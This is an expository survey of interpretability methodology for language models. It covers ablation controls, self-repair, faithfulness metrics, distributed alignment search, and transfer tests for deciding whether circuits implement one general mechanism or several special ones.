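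Zeroing a group of neurons can affect a model's answers on new data more than zeroing random neurons does, even when the group has no visible connection with the content of the answer. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B ten two-option questions about capital cities and selected the 12 neurons whose removal did the most damage. Setting them to zero cut the answer margin (the logit difference between the two options) by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers barely changed it. Zeroing the selected neurons also cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions, so they look like a general mechanism for answering questions about capitals.

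Yavuz then replaced the same neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, and the margin hardly changed. The activations typically varied by only 0.12 around values of about 2.5 from question to question, so they can't carry much information about which city is right. Zeroing the neurons hurt every question alike because it removed a near-constant signal that the model relies on. This background signal also explains why the group transferred to new questions.

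A second study, by Yavuz, used two-step questions and was based on a demonstration in Cammarata's essay. In that demonstration, Qwen3-32B answers a Lion King riddle with "Scar", but answers "Simba" when 18 neurons are removed. Yavuz used three smaller models, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, and questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To get to Scar, a model first has to identify the main character, Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those recorded when the model was asked only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?").

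In 28 of 32 cases across the three models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, and in 26 the model began its written answer with it. Random neurons never had that effect. The groups typically moved the margin by 1.5 to 1.9 times its original size on their own question, but by only 0.1 to 0.2 times on other questions.

Yavuz could test every subset of the 12 neurons because there are only 4,096. Changing the model's preferred answer rarely required all 12. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed it had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama, and for some other questions a single neuron was enough. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. Méloux and colleagues had found such alternatives in toy networks, and Yavuz found them in models trained on ordinary text.

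The evidence fits a simpler explanation for two disjoint subsets than two separate mechanisms. The neurons' effects roughly add up, so when a model favors the right answer by only a small margin, many small groups of neurons can change which answer it favors. Disjoint subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a small margin and only 4 of the 13 with a large one. Yavuz chose the dividing line between small and large margins after seeing some of the results, so the exact split should be read with caution. The disjoint subsets passed the margin test, but Yavuz did not check what the model would write.

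Even in the two-step study, part of the effect was not specific to the intermediate answer. Copying values from a different two-step question cut the margin by a median of 85 to 92%, depending on the model, although those values had nothing to do with Simba. Yavuz therefore recommends adding a *content-matched control* to the random one, in which the same neurons are given their values from other inputs of the same kind. This tests whether the neurons' values on this input matter, whereas the random control tests whether these neurons matter more than others. The experiments used small models and changed activations only at the last word of the prompt, but the control takes little enough compute to use anywhere.

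### Self-repair

Ablation can also make an important part look unimportant, because other parts of the network can compensate for the missing one. This is called *self-repair*. When Wang and colleagues removed GPT-2 small's name movers, the backup heads compensated for them. McGrath and colleagues described a similar phenomenon, the Hydra effect, in which later layers compensate for an ablated one.

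Suppose a model has a logit difference of 3.0, of which head A contributes 2.0, head B contributes 0.2 and everything else contributes 0.8. When a researcher ablates A, B's contribution rises to 1.8, so the total falls only to 2.6. The researcher concludes that A contributes only 0.4, a fifth of the true value. Ablating B alone lowers the total by 0.2, but ablating both heads lowers it by 2.2, far more than the 0.6 sum of the separate drops.

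One precaution is to ablate suspected backups together, as in the last step of the example. Another is to hold all later parts at their ordinary activations while ablating A, so that none of them can compensate. The loss is then A's direct contribution, 2.0. This figure describes the network's normal operation better, but it doesn't predict the effect of actually deleting A, which may be more useful for an editor to know.

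### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Sufficiency tests have a different weakness. Ablating the rest of the network changes the signals that the circuit's parts normally receive from it. Geng, Zhang and colleagues call this *context distortion* in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026). Context distortion let the 26-head IOI circuit outperform the full model on sentences with a doubled name.

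Geng and colleagues tested whether this can make researchers choose the wrong circuit. They ran four automatic search methods on four tasks, three in GPT-2 small and one in a four-layer model, and compared pairs of circuits of equal size. For each circuit they computed two scores:

- *Faithfulness*, F, was high when the circuit's output probabilities stayed close to the full model's on one set of prompts.
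- *Held-out behaviour*, Q, was the share of new prompts on which the circuit gave the same answer as the full model. For the task of comparing years, they counted valid answers instead.

With ordinary resampling ablation, the circuit with the lower Q scored better on F in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. The problem also appeared without a search, when the researchers made the pairs by swapping connections in and out of known circuits.

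Most of these mistakes were small, with the preferred circuit worse by only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points on average. Some disagreement between F and Q is also harmless in principle, because F measures probabilities and Q measures answers, and a small change in probability can flip a close decision. Cruder ablations led to more frequent and larger mistakes. For one search method, zero ablation raised the rate of wrong preferences from 13.2% to 42.9%, and the preferred circuit in those cases was worse by nearly 12 points on average.

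To test whether context distortion was responsible, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs that F had ranked wrongly on both sets of prompts. They kept the circuits unchanged and restored the full model's signals at some of the ablated connections. They looked for restorations that corrected the ranking on the first set of prompts, then checked them on the second. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one restoration worked on both sets. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the tested groups of connections was enough, typically the inputs to a single part.

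This is good evidence that the altered context contributes to wrong rankings. It is weaker evidence of how often it does, because the researchers selected the pairs and allowed up to 50 attempts on each. Restoring a signal may also give a circuit information it could not have computed, so restoration can't simply replace the usual score.

Geng and colleagues measured Q, the yardstick, with everything outside the circuit resampled, so it is subject to context distortion too. They acknowledge that a circuit can match the full model's answers without being the mechanism. Their results show that two reasonable scores often disagree and that the type of ablation affects how often, but they don't show which circuit the network really uses.

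### How much freedom the mapping should have

Interchange interventions avoid some of these problems because the rest of the network keeps running. But a researcher has to decide which activations correspond to which variable, and a variable may be spread over many neurons. The usual solution is *distributed alignment search*, from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). This method learns a reversible function φ, called an alignment map, that converts activations to new coordinates. To make a swap, the researcher applies φ to the activations from both inputs, copies a few new coordinates from one to the other, and applies φ in reverse. Training adjusts φ to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible.

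In the original method, φ is a rotation, so it can combine neurons only linearly. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if φ can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm is a causal abstraction of almost any network that solves the task. Their main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, that every layer can lead to every output, and that the network is big enough to fit the algorithm's variables.

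The proof uses the first two assumptions. If no two inputs share an activation, the activation identifies the input. A complicated enough φ can then map each combination of swapped coordinates to an activation that makes the network give the required answer. The explanation passes the test perfectly, even though φ performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

Sutter and colleagues also found this problem in practice when they tested a simple algorithm for IOI, with one variable for the order of the names, on language models from the Pythia family. With a flexible φ, interchange accuracy reached 100% even on models with random weights. With rotations, it rose during training roughly in step with the model's own ability. Any such study should therefore include an untrained network as a control, because if the algorithm fits that network equally well, the fit is not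 evidence of what training produced.

The flexible maps worked on new sentences but failed when those sentences used names that had not appeared in training. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, base their reply on this kind of failure. They accept the theorem, and even that such a network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map lets someone control the output. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do on inputs nobody has tried. That requires restricting the mapping to representations that the network itself uses.

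They illustrate this with a child who can tell whether two shapes are the same and whether two faces are the same, and can compare the two judgements. If the child has a general notion of sameness, they should be able to apply it to arrows pointing up and down too. If the child fails with arrows, the notion covers only a limited domain. By the same standard, a variable in a network is as general as the range of new inputs it handles correctly.

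Researchers have not settled which restriction to impose. Linear maps are the common choice, but networks may store some information in non-linear ways, and linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map can combine two unrelated directions in a network's activations, one that separates inputs by some property and another that shifts the output. Swapping the property then changes the output, even though the network never connects the two. In Pythia-1B, such a map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, which is not a rule of English.

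Sutter and colleagues found a more plausible-looking case in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. A map only slightly more flexible than a rotation located a variable that seemed to record whether to carry a one. When they removed the two dimensions it occupied, accuracy fell only to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.1% after removing two random dimensions. The variable passed the interchange test but failed the necessity test, so passing the stricter test doesn't make the simpler one unnecessary. Sutter and colleagues note that self-repair could in principle explain the small drop, but a map of the activations also showed the pattern they expect from two unrelated directions.

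### Which tests bear on general and special mechanisms

A sufficiency test can't rule out that an explanation has wrongly merged two special mechanisms into one, as Rai and colleagues' circuit for a mixture of two tasks showed. A necessity test on a mixed dataset can't rule this out either, because ablating a circuit that contains both mechanisms damages the behaviour on all the inputs.

Causal scrubbing can detect when a hypothesis wrongly merges two mechanisms into one, but not when it wrongly splits one mechanism into two. Suppose the adding network computes x + y at L1 for every input, but a researcher claims that it uses one mechanism when z is even and another when z is odd. To test this claim, scrubbing swaps the activations at L1 only between inputs with the same sum and the same parity of z. The general hypothesis has already passed a test that included all of these swaps, so the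 special one passes too. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) describes a related limitation, in which scrubbing gives perfect scores to two accounts that have the same outputs but different intermediate steps.

Interchange interventions are more informative if the two inputs are of different kinds. Suppose another adding network stores x + y at L1 when the sum is below 10 and at a separate location, M, when it is 10 or more, with the unused location at zero. Swaps at L1 then give these results:

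| Inputs in the swap | Swaps at L1 that match "L1 holds x + y" |
|---|---|
| Both sums below 10 | 100% |
| One below 10, one 10 or more | 0% |
| Both 10 or more | 14%, where the two sums happen to be equal |
| All pairs | 33% |

Breaking the results down by kind of input shows where L1's role ends. A researcher who tested only small sums would report a perfect general mechanism. Looking only at the overall figure would make the hypothesis seem poor, and the researcher might miss that it is exactly right for some inputs.

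Testing too broad a location can still make two special mechanisms look like one general mechanism. If a researcher swaps L1 and M together, every swap succeeds because it includes whichever location the network is using. The pair holds x + y on every input, so the hypothesis is true of the pair, but the pair contains two special mechanisms. Before concluding that a mechanism is general, a researcher has to check whether the location divides into parts that serve different inputs.

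## Telling one mechanism from several

A *transfer test* is the most direct way to find out whether a network handles two kinds of input with one mechanism or two. The researcher finds a circuit on the first kind and measures its faithfulness on the second. If one mechanism serves both, the circuit should be about as faithful on the second kind as a circuit found on that kind directly. Rai and colleagues ran this test on variants of four tasks and concluded that several mechanisms can underlie a single task. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran it on common and rare words and concluded that circuits can look different and still do the same thing. Both conclusions can be true because the two teams varied different things.

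### The procedure

1. Vary the inputs and hold the task fixed. Change one aspect at a time, so that a failure points to that aspect. Check that the full model can do the task on every variant, since a faithfulness score means little if the model is guessing.
2. Find a circuit on each variant with the same method and at the same size, and keep some prompts back for testing.
3. Fill in a transfer table, with a row for each circuit, a column for each variant's test prompts, and a faithfulness score in each cell.
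4. Measure the noise. Resampling the test prompts shows how far a score moves by chance. Repeating the search on fresh prompts of the same variant shows how far the circuit itself changes.
5. Only then compare structure. The usual measure is *Jaccard similarity*, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. An *edge* is a connection from one component to another.

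Comparing structure comes last because the overlap between two variants can't be interpreted without a baseline. If two searches on the same variant share only half their edges, then finding the same overlap between different variants isn't evidence of a second mechanism.

Rai and colleagues define the shortfall of a transferred circuit as

Δ(i→j) = f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j)

Here C_i is the circuit found on variant i, and D_j is the test set for variant j. Both scores come from the same test set, so a transfer to a harder variant doesn't count as a failure merely because every circuit scores lower on it. To estimate the noise, they resampled each variant's 200 test prompts twice, scored the variant's own circuit on both samples, and repeated this 2,000 times. The *noise floor* is the 95th percentile of the absolute differences between the paired scores. A transfer fails if the shortfall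 exceeds the larger of the two variants' noise floors.

The median floor was 5.6 points, where a point is 0.01 of faithfulness. It accounts for variation from the choice of test prompts but not from the search. A second search might have returned a better or worse circuit, so the smallest failures are somewhat doubtful.

### Reading a transfer table

*Entity binding* is one of the four tasks. A prompt lists objects and the boxes they are in ("The fan is in box E, the computer is in box H") and then asks what one of the boxes contains. These are scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on lists of eight objects, when the question concerns the third, sixth or eighth object:

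| Circuit found on | Tested on third | Tested on sixth | Tested on eighth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third object | 1.08 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| Sixth object | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Eighth object | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

Noise floors for this model and task ran from about 5 to 22 points. Each pair of variants gives a different outcome:

- *Third and sixth: both directions transfer.* The third-object circuit scores 1.00 on sixth-object questions, above the 0.95 of the circuit found there. In the other direction the shortfall is 1.08 − 1.05 = 0.03, which is below every floor.
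- *Sixth and eighth: one direction transfers.* The eighth-object circuit scores 0.95 on sixth-object questions, the same as their own circuit. The sixth-object circuit falls short on eighth-object questions by 0.93 − 0.51 = 0.42.
- *Third and eighth: neither direction transfers.* The shortfalls are 0.54 and 0.12, and the floor for this pair is 0.058.

These outcomes don't sort the variants into groups. The third and sixth positions appear to share a mechanism, yet the eighth-object circuit transfers to only one of them. A mechanism that changes gradually along the list would produce this pattern. The structural results fit that explanation, since edge overlap was 0.60 to 0.76 for neighbouring positions and fell steadily to 0.41 for the first and eighth. There may be no point in the list where one mechanism stops and another starts.

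The "neither" verdict is also weaker than it looks. A score of 1 means that a circuit matches the full model. On third-object questions, the eighth-object circuit counts as failing because it scores 0.96 and the third-object circuit scores 1.08, even though 0.96 is closer to 1. Of the seven pairs that Rai and colleagues put in this category, three include a circuit that "failed" with a score above 0.9.

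### How a search merges two mechanisms

The mixture of addition and entity-binding prompts that Rai and colleagues made shows how a search can merge two mechanisms. These are the scores in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with each circuit limited to 5% of the model's edges:

| Circuit found on | Tested on addition | Tested on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
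| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity-binding circuits each fail on the other's task. The mixed circuit's edges show that it combines two mechanisms, though its scores don't. Of those edges, 15% appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 28% in both. Only 2% were new, so the search had mostly combined the two circuits.

An uneven mixture can also work. In GPT-2 small, the team mixed IOI with sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated list of names. Once IOI made up 30% of the prompts, the single circuit scored 88% as high as one made for IOI alone.

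Merging occurred in only seven of nine task pairs with plain edge attribution patching, a cruder way of estimating how much each edge matters. In one exception, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on entity binding, so the search had in effect found a circuit for addition alone.

A researcher would rarely mix two tasks by accident, but a single task might already contain such a mixture, which is more worrying. The team tested for this with 32 variants of the four tasks in up to three models. They compared variants only if they differed in one respect, such as list length, word order, or the use of names or letters.

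| Task | Both directions transfer | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe one task. Many pairs also share a circuit, so one poor circuit can spoil the results for several pairs. The table is good evidence that transfer within a task often fails, but it doesn't show how often it fails in general.

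The most consistent failure came from replacing names with letters in IOI ("When Person X and Person Y went to the store"). Circuits did not transfer in either direction in any of the three models. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on names scored 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the letters' own circuit. The circuit found on letters scored 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the names' own circuit. The rule is the same in both versions, and an analyst who had tested only names could easily have called the circuit general.

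### Why one-way transfer is ambiguous

Most of the 136 pairs transferred in only one direction, and that result has at least four possible explanations.

One mechanism may include the other. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) sentences with three people scored 0.98 on both three-person and two-person sentences. The two-person circuit scored 0.90 on two-person sentences but only 0.57 on three-person ones. Perhaps the model handles three people with the two-person mechanism plus an extra step.

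The same scores could also come from two distinct but overlapping mechanisms. The three-person circuit might happen to contain enough of the two-person mechanism to reproduce its answers. Rai and colleagues accept both readings, and the transfer table fits either one. Interchange interventions between the two kinds of sentence could distinguish the readings by testing whether the shared parts play the same role in each.

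A third possibility is that one of the circuits is bad. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the entity-binding circuit for lists of three objects scored 0.41 on its own test prompts. The six circuits for lists of other lengths all scored higher on those prompts, and it scored well below each of them on their own prompts. Those six pairs therefore count as one-way transfers, though the most likely cause is that one search happened to find a poor circuit.

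The circuits may also differ in size. Bayat Makou and colleagues didn't fix the number of edges their search could keep, and in the four largest of their five models, rare-word circuits had more edges than common-word circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, the largest model, rare-word circuits scored 92.1% on common words, while common-word circuits scored 71.7% on rare ones. The larger circuits contained most of the smaller ones' edges, which is enough to explain the difference. On a second task, where rare-word circuits weren't consistently larger, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Rai and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the size at 5% of edges, but a fixed size can leave out edges that a harder variant needs.

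### Grouping the prompts before the search

All of this assumes that the researcher already suspects where the boundary lies. Rai and colleagues also tried to find boundaries automatically, by adding a grouping step before the search:

1. For each prompt, estimate how much every edge contributes to the answer.
2. Keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total, and record it as a list of ones and zeros.
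3. Compress each list to 20 numbers with principal component analysis.
4. Sort the prompts into groups with k-means, a standard method that puts each prompt with the group whose average is nearest.
5. Search for a circuit in each group separately.

The method was tested by hiding the labels and checking whether the groups matched them. With several tasks mixed together, every group in all three models contained prompts from just one task. In GPT-2 small, the circuits from these groups were mostly faithful only on their own task, while circuits from random groups of the same sizes worked on both tasks.

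Within a task, the results were weaker. The usual rule for choosing the number of groups typically gave ten where there were two or three variants, so the researchers set the number by hand, using information that an analyst with an unlabelled dataset wouldn't have.

Even with that help, the method was reliable only for the clearest differences. In the seven pairs with no transfer in either direction, it mostly put the two variants in separate groups. Circuits from those groups covered different variants in four of the seven pairs, with a weaker pattern in a fifth. Random splits produced such a separation in two. For the other pairs, grouping wasn't consistently better than random splitting.

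The method is therefore a source of hypotheses, which is how Rai and colleagues present it. A transfer test still has to confirm them, because a model can use different edges for two groups of prompts but the same mechanism for both.

### Many circuits for one mechanism

Bayat Makou and colleagues studied that possibility. In their main task, a model reads five unrelated words, a target word, ten other words, and the first five again, and then has to produce the target. Copying the target requires the same operation whether the words are common or rare.

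The study drew the words from four frequency bands, matched for word length, and added a control condition that mixed the bands in natural proportions. For each of these five conditions, it ran three searches on fresh prompts in each of five Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 1.4 billion weights, producing 75 circuits in total. The search method, ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), goes through a model's edges one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output.

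In all five models, circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands, which would have suggested specialisation in a purely structural comparison. The difference was statistically reliable but tiny. In Pythia-1.4B, the average Jaccard similarity was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Repeating the search changed the circuit almost as much as changing the words did.

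Three further tests suggested that the circuits all did the same thing:

- *Shared edges.* Edges that appeared in all five conditions weren't enough, and in Pythia-1.4B they recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. But edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million weights.
- *Added edges.* The team took the edges common to all conditions and added others from one band's circuit. In Pythia-1.4B this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 on the other conditions, so 97% of the benefit carried over. The figure for the smallest model was 81%.
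- *Interchange interventions.* The researchers copied the residual stream at the last word from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activation at least 94% of the time, and the rate was practically the same within a band as between bands.

They call this mismatch *phantom specialisation*. They attribute it to the network having several routes that can do the same job, a redundancy that also makes self-repair possible. A search that removes edges one at a time keeps one route and discards the others, and slightly different prompts can change which one it keeps.

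The core analyses were repeated on subject-verb agreement, with 75 more circuits. Between 94% and 99% of the benefit of added edges carried over. Only Pythia-410M showed a reliable advantage for the band the search had run on, a difference of 1.9 percentage points.

### Which connections to keep when scoring

The result depends on how one scores a circuit. *Edge-level evaluation* keeps only the edges the search selected and ablates the rest. *Source-level evaluation* keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge.

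Suppose head A sends its output to heads B, C and D. One circuit includes only the edge from A to B, and another only the edge from A to C. Edge-level evaluation tests these as different circuits. Source-level evaluation restores all three edges in both cases, so both circuits get the same score, even if one of them is missing an edge that the behaviour depends on.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that source-level evaluation raised the accuracy of the edges common to all five conditions by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest. In Pythia-1.4B, it made a set of edges that got about one answer in eight right look almost perfect.

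This matters for transfer tests because restoring unselected edges helps a circuit on every kind of input. A circuit could then appear to transfer through edges that were never part of it, which would hide a real difference between mechanisms. Many earlier comparisons of circuits used whole heads or blocks, which is closer to the source-level approach, so claims of shared mechanisms based on them need checking at the level of edges.

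### Could the test have found two mechanisms?

A failure to find a difference is informative only if the test could have found one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore built a case with two known mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cue tokens. One cue meant the model should copy a token from the prompt, and the other meant it should ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven of the ten models learned both rules.

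In six of the seven, the two rules depended on different parts of the network. Ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but left the memorised answers intact, and ablating the MLP blocks in the same layers did the opposite. The researchers established this before they searched for any circuits.

The same search and transfer tests then separated the rules in all six models. Circuits from repeated searches on one rule transferred almost perfectly to each other and had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.79. Circuits for different rules had a similarity of 0.21, and adding edges from one rule's circuit did not help on the other. So the method can detect two mechanisms, at least when one relies on attention and the other on MLP blocks. Two mechanisms in a large pretrained model might be much harder to tell apart.

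The main experiment could also have missed small differences. An advantage for a circuit's own band had to be at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The experiment found advantages of 1.6 to 2.9 points in all five models. These disappeared under zero ablation, which the researchers take as a sign that resampling ablation had caused them. But zero ablation also reduced the three largest models to near-chance performance, which would have made any difference hard to detect.

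The circuits are also limited in detail. Their edges connect whole components, and each edge is kept or removed at all positions in the prompt at once. Two mechanisms could therefore look like one if they used the same edges at different positions, or different neurons inside the same MLP block. The second possibility is serious because Li and Subramani found neuron circuits for different tasks inside shared MLP blocks.

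### Which results support which verdict

The two studies agree on their most similar tasks. Sequence completion is a copying task much like the one in the Pythia study, and it is the only task on which every pair in the 136 transferred both ways. The failures came from larger changes, such as asking about a different position or replacing names with letters. Those changes may alter the required computation, whereas changing how common the words are does not.

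Comparing only the circuits' structure would have misled both teams. In Rai and colleagues' data, circuit pairs that failed to transfer in either direction had a median Jaccard similarity of 0.45, compared with 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both. Repeated searches on a single band in Pythia-1.4B found circuits that overlapped less than either group, yet they were interchangeable. The search methods and models differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but no fixed level of overlap could separate one mechanism from several.

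| Verdict | Results that would justify it |
|---|---|
| One general mechanism | Both directions transfer under edge-level evaluation. Edges found on most variants recover nearly all the performance. Interchange interventions work between variants, and the same tests separate two mechanisms in a known case. |
| Several special mechanisms | Neither direction transfers, by margins well above the noise. Each circuit is faithful on its own variant, and circuits from repeated searches on one variant do transfer to each other. Edges found on only one variant don't help on the other. |
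| No verdict yet | Only one direction transfers, one of the circuits is poor on its own variant, or the shortfall is close to the noise floor. |

By this standard, the frequency bands justify the first verdict at the level of edges. The change from names to letters in IOI comes closest to justifying the second, but the evidence lacks repeated searches and interchange interventions. Most of the remaining pairs in the 136 that failed to transfer belong in the last row.

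### Name order in IOI

The two families of IOI circuits that Franco and colleagues found in GPT-2 small are a harder case. An early version of their work, *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026), stated that circuits are specific to the prompt even within a fixed task. The later version emphasizes families of prompts more, but still describes the families as using distinct mechanisms.

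Their evidence comes from tracing signals. For each head that attends from one word to another, they split the head's input into contributions from earlier parts of the network, along the directions that the head's weights respond to. They removed the largest contributions until the attention fell below a threshold, then repeated the process for the heads that had supplied those contributions. Two circuits count as similar if they share edges that carry signals in the same directions. This comparison is finer than comparing edges alone, and it let them see that head 9 in layer 9 receives different signals under the two name orders.

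Circuits also grouped by name order in mGPT, a multilingual model, on IOI sentences in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. They grouped first by name order and then by language, so the difference between name orders is unlikely to come from a quirk of English wording.

But Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that the study included no transfer test between the families. The scores that Rai and colleagues report for GPT-2 small help to fill this gap. They used two search methods, EAP-IG and a slower one that ablates each edge directly:

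| Circuit found on sentences where | Tested on | EAP-IG | Direct ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is the first name | Answer first | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| The answer is the first name | Answer second | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| The answer is the second name | Answer first | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| The answer is the second name | Answer second | 0.85 | 0.94 |

With both methods, transfer again works in only one direction. The circuit for second-name answers works about as well on the other order as that order's own circuit does, but the other order's circuit clearly fails on second-name answers. This would make sense if the second-name circuit contained both the "second item" tag and the vaguer cues about parallel structure, but nobody has shown that it does.

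Full transfer in both directions wouldn't have settled the question either, because one edge between two heads can carry different signals for different sentences. A better test would give head 9 in layer 9 the signal it normally receives under the other name order, adjusted to point to the right position. If the head still attended to the correct name, the two signals would have the same function, and the two families would look like one mechanism with two kinds of input.

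## Checking that the result does not depend on the analyst's choices

A circuit search on GPT-2 small selects from tens of thousands of edges, often using a few hundred prompts. The analyst also chooses the search method, the kind of ablation, the score and the size of the circuit. With so many possible circuits and so few prompts, some circuits will score well only because they happen to suit those prompts. An explanation based on such a chance match is *overfitted*. The risk is greater when the analyst uses the same score to find and judge a circuit, because the search has already selected for lucky results on that score.

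If a researcher checks all 156 components of GPT-2 small for a link with some property of the input, and accepts any link that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, about eight components will pass even if none has anything to do with the property. Bennett and colleagues showed this problem in neuroscience in 2009 by putting a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showing it photographs of people. Without a correction for the number of brain locations tested, the standard analysis found locations that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) deliberately repeats the mistake with BERT, an early language model, after giving it random weights. Some directions in its activations still appear to track whether a film review is positive.

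The usual correction is to divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. This limits chance findings, but it doesn't help when several explanations fit the network equally well on every possible input.

### Perfect explanations that contradict each other

*Identifiability* means that only one explanation meets the chosen criteria. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested for it in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1.

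They compared two strategies:

- *Where-then-what* starts by finding a circuit that reproduces the behaviour alone, then works out what each neuron in it computes.
- *What-then-where* starts with an algorithm, then looks for activations that behave like its variables under interchange interventions.

The first strategy yielded 85 circuits that got every answer right, with an average of 536 consistent readings each. One neuron can have several readings because the researcher decides which activations count as "on". Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one input is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if the cut-off for "on" is 0.5, and AND if it is 1.5.

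With the second strategy, they tried only two algorithms and found 159 places in the network where one or the other had an interchange accuracy of 100%, including at least one place for each algorithm.

One algorithm computes XOR as "either input, but not both", applying the same two checks to every input pair, which looks like a general mechanism. Another computes it as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", with a separate gate for each of the two input pairs whose answer is 1, which looks like a pair of special mechanisms. If both algorithms fit a network perfectly, we can't tell from the fit which one it uses.

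As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with where-then-what and from 8 to 3,700 with what-then-where. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, though the decline levelled off after four gates.

The totals make the disagreement look somewhat larger than it is, because two circuits that differ by one connection count separately. The networks are also tiny. But the problem extends beyond logic gates, since Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

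### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One response is that an explanation is good enough if it lets someone predict and control a network, even if different choices by the analyst would have led to another that works equally well. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same results.

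The opposing view is that a mechanistic explanation is meant to identify the steps a network actually takes, and two incompatible accounts of those steps can't both be right. Méloux and colleagues held the purpose and level of detail fixed, so differences in purpose or detail can't explain why the explanations they found conflict.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that someone who believes in one true algorithm still needs evidence that singles it out. It gives a small example where the usual evidence fails. A network copies its input X to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. The table shows what happens when a circuit keeps some nodes and sets the others to 0. The full network outputs 1 in both interventions.

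| Circuit | Matches the network without intervention | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| B | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | Yes | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits are perfectly faithful, and choosing the smallest leaves a tie between A and B. The two interventions rule out every circuit except the one with both nodes. In a large network, however, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

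A researcher can choose between a general and a special account without finding a unique explanation, as long as every explanation that survives the tests leads to the same verdict. In this example they do, because A and B each work on every input, so neither is special. The researcher should therefore report every surviving explanation, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends, and check whether they agree on whether the mechanism is general or special.

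### When analysts choose different settings

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether two competent analysts who used circuit searches to produce this documentation would write compatible accounts.

The study used IOI in GPT-2 small and varied seven choices: the search method, the ablation, the altered prompts that supply replacement activations, the score, the size cut-off, the wording and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the cut-off. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a claim about where it was concentrated (early, middle or late layers) and how large it was (sparse, moderate or distributed).

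The *flip rate* is the probability that two analyses give different claims:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here n_c is the number of analyses that gave claim c, and N is the total number of analyses. The flip rate was 73.2%, and the highest possible rate with nine claims is about 89%. The most common claim was a distributed circuit in the early layers (41% of analyses), followed by a sparse circuit in the late layers (28%). The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined edges.

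Circuit size explains part of this. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 edges, and a 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge one still has an overlap of only 0.1%. When circuits of different sizes were compared, the flip rate was 0.73 for the real circuits and 0.68 for random ones. Among circuits of equal size, it fell to 0.27 for the real circuits and 0.42 for random ones. The random circuits had the lower rate when sizes were mixed because large random circuits touch every component and so all produce the same claim.

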